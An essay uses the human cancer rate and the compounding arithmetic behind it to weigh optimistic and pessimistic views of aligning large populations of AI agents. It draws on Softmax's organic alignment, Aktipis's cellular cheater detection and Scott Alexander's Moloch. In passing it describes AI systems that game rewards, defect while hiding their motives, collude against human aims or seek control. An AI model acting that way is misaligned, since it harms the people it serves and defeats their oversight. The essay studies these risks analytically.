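# Does the human cancer rate show that biological alignment succeeds or fails?

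## The two figures and how one produces the other

Biological alignment means keeping a body's cells working for the good of the whole body. The term rests on an analogy between the trillions of cells in a human body and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people now run in large numbers. Cancer, in which some cells stop serving the body, corresponds to an AI system that stops serving the people it works for. The discussion relies mainly on two figures. A human body goes through about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) cell divisions in a lifetime, and about 39 in 100 Americans are diagnosed with invasive cancer at some point in their lives. Some writers on AI risk cite the first figure as proof that vast numbers of agents can cooperate reliably, while others cite the second as proof that even evolution, over hundreds of millions of years, could not make cooperation reliable.

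Cancer arises about once in every 20 quadrillion cell divisions. Over all the divisions in a human lifetime, that rate adds up to a nearly two in five risk of developing cancer.

### Divisions, mutations, clones and malignancies

In cell division, one cell grows, copies its DNA and splits into two. The National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* describes how the body uses this process to grow and to replace cells that die from age or damage. The copying is very accurate, but a human cell has to copy six billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, every time it divides, and according to the article *Peto's Paradox* it inevitably makes some mistakes, called mutations. *A simple algebraic cancer equation* (Calabrese and Shibata, 2010) puts the normal rate at around one mutation per billion bases per division. At that rate, a cell gains about six new mutations each time it divides, and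 any particular gene of a thousand letters has a one in a million chance of changing. Most mutations make no difference to the cell, but a few fall in the genes that control when it divides, how it repairs its DNA and when it dies.

A mutated cell passes its mutation to all its descendants, which together form a clone. A mutation that speeds up division or improves survival lets the clone outgrow its neighbours. In the foreword to DeGregori's *Adaptive Oncogenesis* (2018), the cancer biologist Robert Weinberg explains that the clone can expand, perhaps to millions of cells, making it plausible that one of them will acquire a further mutation and start a faster-growing clone inside the first. Many adult tumours may need half a dozen such rounds, which usually take decades. Weinberg interprets each round as the breach of one more barrier against tumours, such as the signalling circuits that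 restrain growth or the immune system's attacks on abnormal cells.

Many of the growths that result are harmless, or nearly so. According to the National Cancer Institute's *tumor* entry, benign tumours may grow large but do not invade nearby tissue, whereas malignant ones can invade it and spread through the blood and lymph. Malignancy is therefore another word for invasive cancer. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) classes a cancer as in situ while it remains in the layer of cells where it began, and as invasive once its cells have penetrated beyond that layer. The lifetime risk of 39 in 100 leaves out nearly all in situ cancers.

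### What the analogy compares

In AI research, alignment is the effort to build systems that do what people intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The paper *Interactive Alignment* (2026) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the view that the fundamental challenge is to design systems whose objectives remain compatible with human values. Developers usually train a system by rewarding some measure of good behaviour, but the measure captures only part of what they care about. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) lists the known difficulties: capable systems may pursue objectives in unintended ways, they can game their reward signals, and human preferences are hard to specify and easy to satisfy superficially.

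Both papers move from single systems to populations of them. *Interactive Alignment* examines whether alignment can last in an evolving population of interacting agents, and proposes borrowing ideas from research on bacterial colonies and human societies. A multicellular body is a population of the same general kind, with a very long evolutionary record. Biologists who study cancer's evolution already describe it in these terms. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* presents cancer as cheating within a cooperative system of cells, found in humans, clams and cacti alike. *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation* defines it as the disease that occurs when cells fail to contribute to normal tissue function and "divide selfishly". Cells have no motives, so "selfishly" is shorthand for the fact that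 a line of cells that divides faster leaves more descendants.

A cell stands for an AI system, or for one agent among many, and the body stands for the whole that those agents should serve. A cell division stands for an occasion when something could go wrong, such as a task someone gives an AI system, and the number of these occasions is the exposure. A malignancy stands for a misaligned system that does serious damage.

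*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) draws a very literal comparison between cancer cells and "mesa-optimizers", which are learned components inside an AI system that pursue their own goals. It describes both as drawing resources from the network that sustains them until the network collapses. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also treats cancer as the defection of parts from a collective, but adds that "robot cancer" is not yet an issue because engineers mostly build machines from parts with very little autonomy. That is true of circuits and subroutines, but it is much less reassuring about groups of AI agents that each plan and act, the case *Interactive Alignment* addresses.

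The analogy between cells and AI systems is loose at one important point. A cancerous clone that destroys the body also destroys itself, because it is part of the body, whereas an AI system is separate from the people it ought to serve and could harm them and keep running. This difference matters for any conclusion about what keeps the units aligned, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which uses only the numbers of units, occasions and failures.

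### Where ten quadrillion comes from

The usual source for the exposure is Weinberg's textbook, *The Biology of Cancer*. BioNumbers' *Number of cell divisions in an average human lifespan*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, quotes the textbook's figures of almost 10^14 cells in the adult body and as many as 10^16 divisions in a lifetime. The entry also gives a rough check based on red blood cells, which outnumber every other type of cell in the body and last on the order of 100 days. A body that lives for 100 years therefore replaces them about 300 times. Multiplying 300 by 3 × 10^13, the database's figure for the number of cells in the body, gives 9 × 10^15 divisions. The textbook and the check differ threefold on the number of cells, so these estimates are rough.

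A better check became available in 2021, when Ron Sender and Ron Milo of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel estimated how many cells of each main type the body contains and how long each type lives. Around 330 billion cells die every day and roughly the same number of new ones replace them, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021). To turn this into a count of divisions, note that a division makes two cells out of one and so adds exactly one cell. A body of constant size must then carry out as many divisions as it loses cells. Over 80 years that comes to

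330 billion × 365 × 80 ≈ 9.6 × 10^15 divisions.

Growth to adulthood adds little to the lifetime total of cell divisions. Producing an adult body of 30 trillion cells from one fertilised egg takes about 30 trillion divisions, or about a third of one per cent of that total. The actual number is higher because cells also die during growth, but not by enough to change the order of magnitude.

The number is sound as a count of divisions but more doubtful as a count of opportunities for cancer. Blood accounts for about 90% of the daily turnover. *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis* breaks down the same data further, attributing 65% of all turnover to red cells and another 18% to neutrophils, a kind of white cell. Mature red cells have no nucleus and cannot divide, and neutrophils die within days. So most of the ten quadrillion divisions go into producing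 cells that could not found a clone.

### Where thirty-nine in a hundred comes from

Lifetime risk is the chance of receiving at least one cancer diagnosis between birth and death. The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts it at 39.2% for men and 38.7% for women. The risk of dying of cancer is less than half as high, at 17.7% for men and 16.4% for women. These percentages combine the rates for people of every age in a few recent years, so they describe a hypothetical person who lives a whole life under those rates, not a group followed from birth to death.

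They also leave out the two most common skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, and all in situ cancers except those of the bladder. *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* (Little, Hendry and Puskin, 2016) lists a lifetime incidence of 30% for basal cell carcinoma alone.

World figures look much lower than American ones. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 20.6 million new cases and 9.8 million deaths in 2024, and states that about one person in five develops cancer, while one man in nine and one woman in 13 die of it. The global percentages run only to the age of 75 and are calculated as if nothing else killed people first, whereas the American ones cover the whole of life and allow for other causes of death. The gap therefore doesn't show that Americans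 are twice as prone to the disease.

But some of the gap is real. A man's risk of developing cancer before 75 is about 11% in the least developed countries and over 30% in the most developed. His risk of dying of cancer varies far less, from about 8% to 12%. Sung and colleagues found the widest contrast in thyroid cancer, which is diagnosed more than seven times as often in richer countries as in poorer ones. Breast cancer is more common in richer countries but deadlier in poorer ones. Differences in habits, infections, age at death and the number of cancers doctors find all contribute.

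The American figure is therefore unlikely to be a constant of human biology. The American Cancer Society estimates that at least 40% of newly diagnosed cancers in US adults, excluding non-melanoma skin cancers, are potentially avoidable, including the 19% associated with cigarette smoking. Any failure rate based on 39 in 100 partly reflects tobacco use and screening.

### The compounding formula

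Let p be the chance that one cell division gives rise to a malignancy, and N the number of divisions in a lifetime. The chance that a single division passes safely is 1 − p. If every division is a separate trial with the same p, the chance that all of them pass safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance P of at least one malignancy is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

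The second form, where e is the constant 2.718, is accurate when p is very small. The product pN is the average number of malignancies per lifetime.

Nobody can observe the per-division rate p directly, so it has to be calculated from the risk P. With P = 0.39, e^(−pN) is 0.61 and pN is about 0.49. Dividing by N = 10^16 gives p ≈ 4.9 × 10^−17, or about 1 in 20 quadrillion. The average number of malignancies per person, pN, is higher than the fraction of people affected, 0.39, because some people have more than one. If the formula held exactly, 61 people in 100 would never have a malignancy, 30 would have one and 9 would have two or more.

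Counting deaths instead of diagnoses changes the rate modestly. In the foreword to DeGregori's book, Weinberg takes cancer to cause roughly 20% of deaths and estimates one lethal cancer in "almost 10^17" divisions. He rounds up generously, since 0.2 lethal cancers per 10^16 divisions is one per 5 × 10^16. Current American mortality figures give nearly the same rate, about one per 5.4 × 10^16.

The relation between p and P is far from a straight line, as other values of p show when N stays at 10^16:

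| Chance of a malignancy per division | Average malignancies per life | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10^15 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 2 × 10^15 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 2 × 10^16 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 2 × 10^17 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10^18 | 0.01 | 1% |

A failure rate of one in a trillion per cell division would give each person ten thousand cancers, even though it would be superb in almost any branch of engineering. A rate a thousand times lower would still leave practically nobody free of the disease. Lifetime risk changes visibly only within a narrow band of rates, and the human rate lies inside that band. Reducing lifetime risk to 1% would require a per-division rate about 49 times lower, which would bring pN down from 0.49 to 0.01.

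Yearly totals for the United States give almost exactly the same rate as the lifetime calculation, without using the formula or assuming a lifespan. At 330 billion cell divisions a day, one person has about 1.2 × 10^14 a year, and some 340 million Americans have about 4 × 10^22. The American Cancer Society expects 2,114,850 new cases in the United States in 2026, or one per 19 quadrillion divisions. Worldwide, 20.6 million cases among about 8.2 billion people give one case per 48 quadrillion divisions. The global rate is lower partly because the world's population is younger than America's. Both calculations assume that children have as many cell divisions as adults, which makes the rates look slightly lower than they are.

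### Changing the denominator

One in 20 quadrillion is a rate per division. Nothing obliges anyone to count divisions, and the same 0.49 malignancies per life can produce very different rates:

| What is counted | Number in an 80-year life | Number per malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| All cell divisions | 10^16 | 20 quadrillion |
| Cells in the adult body | 3 × 10^13 | 60 trillion |
| Stem-cell divisions, where estimates exist | 6 × 10^12 | 12 trillion |
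| Years of life | 80 | 160 |

The best argument for a different denominator is that mutations can build up only in cell lineages that stay in the body, which are maintained by long-lived stem cells. The lining of the colon, for example, consists of about 15 million small pits called crypts. Each has around 2,000 cells, of which only a few near the base are stem cells. The rest descend from those stem cells, and the gut sheds them within days, along with any new mutations they carry. Calabrese and Shibata therefore count only stem cells as cells at risk.

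*Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions* describes the biologist John Cairns's suggestion that fast-renewing tissues may get less cancer than their total number of cell divisions would imply, because they separate long-lived stem cells from short-lived "transit" cells. Cairns also proposed that stem cells keep the old template strands of DNA and pass the newer strands, which contain more copying errors, to the transit cells.

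A much-debated study relating stem-cell divisions to cancer risk produced estimates of lifetime divisions for a number of tissues. The estimates for the tissues that Little and colleagues list, counting blood only once, add up to about 6 × 10^12, less than a thousandth of all cell divisions. This sum is rough. It omits breast and prostate, the most common sites of cancer in American women and men, and more than half of it comes from the skin's basal cells, whose cancers the 39% excludes. Without the basal cells, the cancer rate would be nearer 1 in 5 trillion stem-cell divisions.

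The lifetime risk of cancer is 39% whether we count all cell divisions or only stem-cell divisions, but the body looks more impressive when we count them all. The rate per division is then a thousand times lower, because tissues are built so that most divisions happen in cells that will soon be gone. It is fair to credit the body with this arrangement, which is itself a defence, but also fair to object that the lower rate comes from counting divisions that carried hardly any danger. Anyone comparing this rate with an AI's failure rate per task must first decide which divisions resemble tasks, or the comparison means little.

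### A rate that climbs with age

The formula's assumption that p is the same for every division is far from true. If p were constant, a man would have had five-eighths of his lifetime exposure by age 50 and would face a risk of about 27% by then. The actual risk is 3.4%, according to the American Cancer Society's *Probability (%) of Developing Invasive Cancer During Selected Age Intervals by Sex* (2026). For men who are free of cancer at the start of each period, the risk is 11.3% between 50 and 64 and 31.4% between 65 and 84. If the risk is spread evenly over the years in each age band, the risk per year is about 27 times as high for men aged 65 to 84 as for those under 50. Women have a higher risk than men before 50, at 6.0%, but a lower risk between 65 and 84, at 24.3%.

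Little and colleagues report that in adults, incidence rises roughly as the fourth to sixth power of age for most cancers of epithelial tissue, which forms the skin and the linings of organs. Doubling a person's age therefore multiplies the yearly risk by about 16 to 64. Stem-cell divisions accumulate much more slowly with age. *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* compared registry data for ages 40 to 80 with the number of stem-cell divisions up to each age. It found that within most tissues, risk rises much more steeply with additional divisions than it does across tissues.

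Calabrese and Shibata's equation offers one explanation. It applies the compounding formula twice, first to the mutations within a cell and then to the cells within an organ. Suppose a colon stem cell becomes cancerous only after mutations have disrupted six separate control pathways, and each pathway has a 3 in a million chance of being disrupted in any one division. All six are extremely unlikely to be disrupted in the same division, but the cell keeps its mutations, so they can accumulate over many divisions. A stem cell that divides every four days has divided about 7,300 times by the age of 80. By then, the chance is about 2% for any given pathway and about 1 in 10 billion for all six. With eight stem cells in each of 15 million crypts, or 120 million in all, the risk of colorectal cancer is a little over 1%.

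The American Cancer Society gives a lifetime risk of about 4%, so the equation's estimate is within a factor of about three. By age 40 the cells have divided half as many times, and the equation gives a risk about sixty times smaller. This steep change in risk is the useful result. The match with real data is weaker evidence because Calabrese and Shibata chose the number of pathways and of stem cells to fit the data, and they acknowledge that five adjustable parameters could fit almost anything. DeGregori disputes the emphasis on accumulating mutations and argues that ageing tissue favours mutated clones that healthy young tissue would hold back.

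On either account, 1 in 20 quadrillion is an average. Most divisions carry almost no risk, while a much smaller number, late in life and in cells that already have several mutations, carry far more. The compounding formula still works if p varies, because the sum of all the separate chances replaces pN, and that sum is still about 0.49. (The formula also treats the divisions as independent, although the cells of one clone share their mutations.) But the average cannot predict the risk for a different exposure, such as a longer life. With a constant p, a life of 160 years would carry a cancer risk of about 62%. If incidence instead rises with at least the fourth power of age, the average number of malignancies in such a life would be more than thirty times the present number, and almost everyone would get cancer.

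The lifetime figure is also lower because many men die of something else before they are diagnosed with cancer. Based on the American Cancer Society's age bands, a man who was certain to reach 85, and who then also faced the oldest age group's risk, would have at least a 52% chance of a diagnosis, compared with the actual figure of 39%.

### Three readings

Some people consider the rate a success because ten quadrillion cell divisions, each a chance for cancer to start, produce less than one malignancy per lifetime. They infer that very large populations of agents can be made to cooperate. Others count people instead of divisions and consider the rate a failure. They infer that if cooperation among cells still breaks down in about two in five lives after such a long period of evolution, nobody should expect AI systems to do better. A third interpretation is that the rate measures how much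 cancer natural selection tolerates, and is therefore weak evidence of how reliable cooperation could become. This interpretation draws on DeGregori's remark to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that natural selection invests in bodies as a means of "maximizing return on investment".

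## The case that the rate shows success

Most people who draw hope about alignment from the human body point to the existence of large bodies of cooperating cells and treat cancer as the exception, without citing a rate. The existence of such bodies shows that cooperation on this scale is possible, but only a rate can show how dependable it is.

In an online debate about whether copies of one AI could ever disagree, one side compared the copies to bone cells and skin cells, the other side brought up cancer, and someone replied by asking how common cancer is per moment of a cell's existence. Nobody gave a number. Robert Weinberg has estimated one, but he was writing about tumours, not AI. The strict form of the argument, which relies on the rate itself, therefore has to be assembled from the statements of people who each made part of it.

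### Organic alignment

The best-known version comes from Softmax, a small AI research company led by Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. The company's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the healthy development of the whole group. Multicellularity is a leading example. Liver cells and muscle cells do different work, but in Softmax's view they share the more basic goal of keeping the organism flourishing. The statement doesn't give a failure rate or mention cancer.

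Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, its name for the usual approach at AI companies, in which a person or a set of rules controls the system. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax thinks becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. Control would then work best on weak systems, which need it least. Organic alignment should improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at working out its part in the whole.

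In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, the host, Patrick McKenzie, raised cancer as a case where the comparison with cells breaks down. Shear answered that people do get cancer, but "you usually don't get cancer", and that the immune system is not the main reason. He said cells are not constantly trying to defect, just as most people are not trying to become criminals. In his view, immune systems and police forces exist to catch the exceptions, and care is the main reason most cells and people don't defect.

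He uses "care" to mean that a cell has a model of itself and of the whole it belongs to, registers how far it has drifted from its role, and acts to return to it. His best evidence is that cells exposed to a substance that damages DNA will kill themselves rather than become cancerous. He accepts that cells do not know they are aligned. He thinks dogs experience belonging to a pack, and humans can also choose which groups to join, which is the ability he wants AI systems to have. He added in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* that cells never finish aligning. For example, the body constantly adjusts how many red blood cells it makes.

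Shear's "usually" is true of Americans, but only narrowly, since about 61 in 100 are never diagnosed with cancer. His claim is impressive only if we count cells or cell divisions instead of people, and he gives no figure for either.

Shear writes that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, whereas failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. The drawback of organic alignment is that every agent has to keep aligning itself and can make a mistake at any step. Asked whether it would survive if attack turned out to be much easier than defence, Shear replied that it needs both cells that generally try to stay aligned, and are good at it, and an immune system that steps in when they fail. He also counts endless self-enlargement as a cancerous goal, so an AI that set out to take control of everything would already count as cancerous.

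The questioner was not satisfied, with good reason, because an immune system offers false security if attackers have a large enough advantage. Shear may be offering a trade, with more small failures and fewer enormous ones. That would be a good trade if the small failures stayed small, but a case of cancer that is a small failure for the population often kills the person who has it. An American's risk of dying of cancer is more than two-fifths of the risk of being diagnosed with it.

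### What Softmax has built

Softmax's research plan starts with simple game worlds in which many agents learn at once from rewards. Small groups should learn to align, and each successful group should then act as a larger agent. The process should repeat at larger scales until it can include people.

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes an early attempt to measure progress. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random, scores each team as a whole, and works out which agents raise their team's score. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, robots keep a colony running on an asteroid while a rogue swarm attacks it. The robots can communicate only by moving and showing a few symbols, so they have to guess what their teammates are trying to do. PyPI's *cogames* records that the company has since retired the game's software in favour of a system named Coworld. Softmax's *Train,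 eval, test, repeat* presents the current product, a set of multiplayer leagues where people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. Outsiders can add games to the leagues. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists two October 2026 essays by Shear and his colleague David Bloomin, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and the other on the main approaches to alignment.

These projects test whether agents make good teammates. The claim about bodies is that betrayal is extremely rare, and team scores are a poor way to check that. An agent could raise its team's average score over thousands of games and still do something disastrous once in a million games, which would barely change the average.

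In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026), a member of Softmax's staff, hopes for a world of many cooperating agents, resembling multicellular life, but admits that the record of such life includes "disastrous cancers" and evolutionary arms races. AI agents might also learn to defect and hide their motives faster than anything in nature. The essay discusses a poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. Those who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. AI models that answered quickly often chose blue, the cooperative option, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal does not think the results are conclusive, but worries that training on mathematics and programming may teach models to reason their way out of cooperation.

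The comparison has a serious problem because cells cannot reason about payoffs. A cell's cooperation has to withstand mutation and stress, but never a good argument for defecting.

### Catching cells that cheat

Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation at Arizona State University, gives much more of the credit to enforcement. She came to cancer research from computer models of social behaviour, in which cheaters generally outcompete cooperators unless something such as genetic relatedness or a norm of reciprocity restrains them. In Scientific American she describes the restraints on cells in a body. A cell can normally divide only when its neighbours trigger the release of growth signals. Inside the cell, the gene TP53 responds to a combination of signs of trouble, such as a rising number of mutations or a build-up of faulty proteins. Its protein can stop the cell from dividing and start DNA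 repair, and if the damage is too great it makes the cell kill itself. Neighbouring cells and the immune system destroy many of the abnormal cells that remain.

People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare condition, inherit only one copy of TP53 instead of two and become extremely susceptible to cancer, which shows how much one layer of defence against cancer matters. Aktipis also cites a 2019 study in which Anna Trigos of the Peter MacCallum Cancer Center in Australia and her team examined tumours from more than 9,000 patients. The mutations had often damaged genes that regulate cooperation between cells, including those that suppress much older, single-celled behaviour.

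Aktipis spoke optimistically about cellular cooperation in a lecture reported in Harvard Gazette's *Before cancer kills, it cheats*. She said that some 30 trillion cells cooperate in a human body, far beyond anything a human society could hope for, and credited a "multilayer system of cellular cheater detection". But she considers cancer an inevitable by-product of cooperation, and thinks medicine should manage it because it is unlikely ever to disappear. The 30 trillion figure is the number of cooperating cells, not a failure rate, and she draws conclusions about treatment rather than AI.

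Aktipis and Shear agree that bodies succeed at aligning their cells but disagree about why. Shear's view implies that AI developers should put most of their effort into what their systems care about, while Aktipis's implies that they should put at least as much into permissions, monitoring and shutdown controls. Li-Fraumeni syndrome favours Aktipis's view, since one missing copy of a single control gene does so much harm. Shear could fairly answer that a damaged cell which kills itself is showing what he means by care, so part of the disagreement is over words. But the mechanism matters more than the name, and in cells it includes a built-in means of self-destruction that the cell did not choose.

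She also points out that cancer cells cooperate, which should trouble anyone who treats cooperation as good in itself. The cells produce growth factors for one another and help to hide one another from immune cells. One study she cites found that clusters of tumour cells in the bloodstream are 23 to 50 times as likely to start new tumours as single cells. A population of AI agents could likewise become very good at working together for a purpose that no human wanted.

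### Cancer as a lost connection

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) offers a different explanation of why cells cooperate and draws the most explicit lessons for AI. It starts from the idea of a cognitive light cone, the size of the largest goal an agent can actively pursue. A single cell pursues tiny goals, such as keeping its acidity within bounds, but a group of cells can pursue far larger ones. For example, if an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a leg, its cells rebuild the correct shape and then stop.

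In their view, electrical signals make this possible. The signals pass between cells through small channels called gap junctions, and the connected network stores a target shape that no single cell holds. A mutation or lasting stress can cut a cell off from the network. The cell then falls back on the goals of its single-celled ancestors, mainly to multiply, move and feed, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. On this account, cancer cells "just have smaller selves" and are no more selfish than normal cells.

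Lyons and colleagues cite medical evidence that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours by interrupting communication, even without earlier genetic changes, and that experimenters have prevented or reversed some tumours by altering electrical signals. Like Aktipis, they call cancer inevitable, but they have their own reason for optimism, since a cell that has gone wrong may be recoverable if something reconnects it to other cells.

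Lyons and colleagues then generalise from cancer to externalities, costs that one party imposes on another without the other's agreement. In economies, prices are the connecting signal. When someone's bread goes mouldy and they buy another loaf, the price rises slightly and other shoppers buy a little less, as though the problem were partly theirs. Lyons and colleagues infer that alignment belongs to a whole system and that it makes no sense to ask whether one agent is aligned in isolation. In their view, developers should worry less about giving an AI the right values and more about whether the larger system registers its effects on others. They propose bringing AI systems into markets and other institutions that already coordinate people.

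Extending the argument from gap junctions to prices is a big leap. Prices leave out many harms, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge when they mention taxes and subsidies as repairs. A capable agent can also manipulate a price in a way that a cell cannot manipulate the voltage of a tissue. The proposal gives no failure rate, and it makes the usual rate harder to interpret, because if cancer can begin with a lost connection as well as a copying error, cell divisions are not the only opportunities for failure.

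### The tumour as superintelligence

A bolder version of the optimistic case compares superintelligence itself to cancer. In its thought experiment, set before multicellular life, some cells in a film of bacteria predict the arrival of a "super-cell" with no limits on its growth or lifespan. It would outcompete and eat ordinary cells, so any group of cells that held back from becoming one would lose out. Something like the super-cell did arise, because cells that shed those limits become cancer cells. But tumours did not take over the Earth. Ordinary cells organised themselves into bodies, and trillions of them working together eventually flew to the moon. On this view, humanity should likewise improve its ability to cooperate instead of building an all-powerful machine.

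Critics reply that cancer fails because it exhausts its supplies and dies with its host, not because normal cells defeat it. Those who see the rate as a success accept part of this, but add that bodies stop many faulty cells early and that doctors successfully treat some of the rest.

The concession weakens the argument considerably. Bodies outnumber tumours on Earth partly because a tumour that takes over one body usually can't spread to another, and an AI system would not have that limit. Medicine doesn't help the argument much either, because a surgeon is outside the patient's body and safe from the tumour, whereas people facing a superintelligence would be in the position of the body's cells.

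### The argument in full

Assembled from these sources and from the rate, the optimistic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human body consists of some 30 trillion cells, descended from free-living ancestors and able, if they break the rules, to multiply at the body's expense.
2. Only about one in 20 quadrillion of their divisions leads to a malignancy.
3. The rate is that low because of mechanisms that keep cells cooperating.
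4. People can build mechanisms that do the same job for AI agents.
5. AI agents governed by such mechanisms would fail rarely enough for people to live with the failures.

Therefore very large populations of AI agents can be kept aligned.

The first two premises are sound, apart from the rough estimates behind them. The third is partly true. Some of the rarity comes only from counting blood-cell divisions, but the body's defences do account for a great deal. Calabrese and Shibata's colon model, in which a stem cell turns cancerous once six control pathways have failed, gives an idea of how much. Changing the number of pathways, and nothing else, gives these results:

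| Pathways that must fail | Average number of cancerous stem cells by age 80 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 |

Each extra pathway divides the number by about 46. The figures are only as good as the model, but they support the most useful lesson in the optimistic case, that no single safeguard has to be very reliable. In the model, six safeguards that each fail in one cell out of fifty together keep the colon free of cancer in about 99 lives out of 100.

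The lesson applies to AI only if, as in cells, a failure must get past every layer of protection before it does harm, and no single fault can disable several layers at once. A cell usually needs decades to lose all six pathways, but an AI system that acquires a bad goal in training may then need only an opportunity to do harm.

### From rare to tractable

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which the rate does little to support. People may not soon find a solution to a problem just because nature has one. Birds showed that heavy objects could fly, but human flight still took centuries of attempts. The *Complex Systems* conversation includes an evolutionary explanation of why cells cooperate, in which the cells that did so propagated and the rest died out over a couple of hundred million generations. That is a fair account of how the rate became so low, but AI developers could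 not copy the process because it required an enormous number of animals to die.

There are reasons to think the problem might be solvable with effort. The rate is clearly adjustable, since it is far lower in humans than in mice. People can also design things on purpose and learn from biology without repeating its history. But these reasons would be just as good if the human rate were ten times higher or lower, so the figure of one in 20 quadrillion adds almost nothing to them.

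Nearly all the cells of a body carry copies of the same genome, so when a cell dies for the body, copies of its genes survive in the other cells. Copies of one AI model resemble one another in much the same way, but they do not resemble people. A population of AI agents could therefore also be well aligned in the organic sense and still regard humans as outsiders, or even as parasites. Shear has acknowledged how badly this can go. He told McKenzie that once humans had used language to take over the planet, any other creature "better hope that you're inside the thing that humans like". Softmax intends to include people in the whole from the start, but nothing in the biology guarantees that they would stay in it.

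Shear also accepts that his method could not produce an AI that matches a fixed specification. He sees this as a merit, because any written account of goodness will be wrong somewhere, and a powerful system that obeys flawed orders is dangerous. Organic alignment therefore does not try to prevent misalignment as AI developers usually define it, and an AI that Shear considers aligned could still be misaligned by their definition.

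### Evolution's choice of method

Softmax also prefers the organic route because evolution has produced it more often than any other way of aligning living things. Critics answer that this may reflect evolution's limits rather than the method's merits. Natural selection cannot plan. It modifies what already exists, and each intermediate stage has to survive. It could never have designed from the top down, so the absence of such design in nature is not evidence that top-down design works badly.

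The objection is good, but it does not show that top-down control works well either. It removes one argument for organic alignment, so the two approaches have to be compared on other evidence.

Bodies are a doubtful example of alignment without hierarchy. Every cell begins with a copy of the same genome, needs signals from outside before it can divide, and carries genes that will destroy it if it becomes too damaged. Aktipis calls these genes "the cooperation police". An AI company would be following the body quite closely if it gave every agent the same fixed rules, required approval before an agent could copy itself, and installed an automatic kill switch. Softmax would call that system hierarchical.

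## The case that the rate shows failure

A pessimist can accept everything Aktipis says about the body's defences and still point out how often they fail. The pessimist can also doubt that people will align AI systems better in a few decades than evolution has aligned cells.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in that form. It comes up mainly in online discussions of an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and nobody there gives a rate. Better-known pessimists, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argue from natural selection and computer security instead. Like people who argue from cancer, they expect failures that no defence can rule out, but their arguments don't depend on anyone getting cancer.

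### Cells that outcompete their neighbours

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander collects examples of what he calls multipolar traps, in which competition rewards each participant for giving up something that all of them value. In an arms race, for example, every country would be better off if all of them had smaller armies, but none dares to disarm alone, so they all spend the money and end up no safer.

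Cancer is the ninth of Alexander's fourteen examples. A cell that spends its resources on copying itself can outcompete its neighbours until its descendants kill the body. In his account, only the immune system holds this incentive in check. He also mentions that some cancer cells defect against the rest of their tumour, which slows the tumour's growth. If AI agents behaved similarly, the misaligned ones might get in each other's way, but Aktipis's evidence that tumour cells help one another suggests that this is unreliable.

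Alexander lists four things that keep defectors from always winning: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and competition that happens to reward serving people, as when a coffee plantation has to please its customers and keep its workers. He fears that technology will weaken all four, and hopes for a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Cancer is one illustration of this pattern, and his argument doesn't use its frequency.

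Critics reply that the argument wrongly implies that multicellular bodies shouldn't exist. If agents that sacrifice the common good always outbreed the rest, the cells of the earliest multicellular organisms should have gone back to living alone, which they were still able to do.

That reply refutes the claim that defectors always win, but Alexander's argument doesn't need a claim that strong. His supporters must still explain why the restraints have held for so long in bodies but would fail among AI systems. The most likely explanation is that cells compete at two levels. Within a body, a fast-dividing clone outcompetes its neighbours, but it almost always dies when the body dies. Bodies that suppress such clones for long enough have more offspring, so the genes that persist are mostly those of bodies with good defences. Aktipis described in a lecture how cancer cells evolve to exploit the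 body and bodies evolve to suppress them, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018).

AI systems would get the same protection only if many separate groups of them existed and the badly governed groups collapsed without dragging down the others. (Alexander's Gardener would have no rivals to replace it, so it would need to lose only once.)

Some of Alexander's defenders answer the critics by pointing to cancer. They argue that a tumour is a body partly returning to single-celled life, and that evolution has still not produced an immune system that reliably prevents it. This is the closest anyone comes to a pessimistic argument from cancer, and it depends on the word "reliably". The same discussion includes the opposite inference, that animals have had cancer throughout their history and are still here.

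*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that his conclusions weaken if people are only 95% selfish. This is plausible for people, but it would help with AI agents only if developers knew how to make them 5% unselfish.

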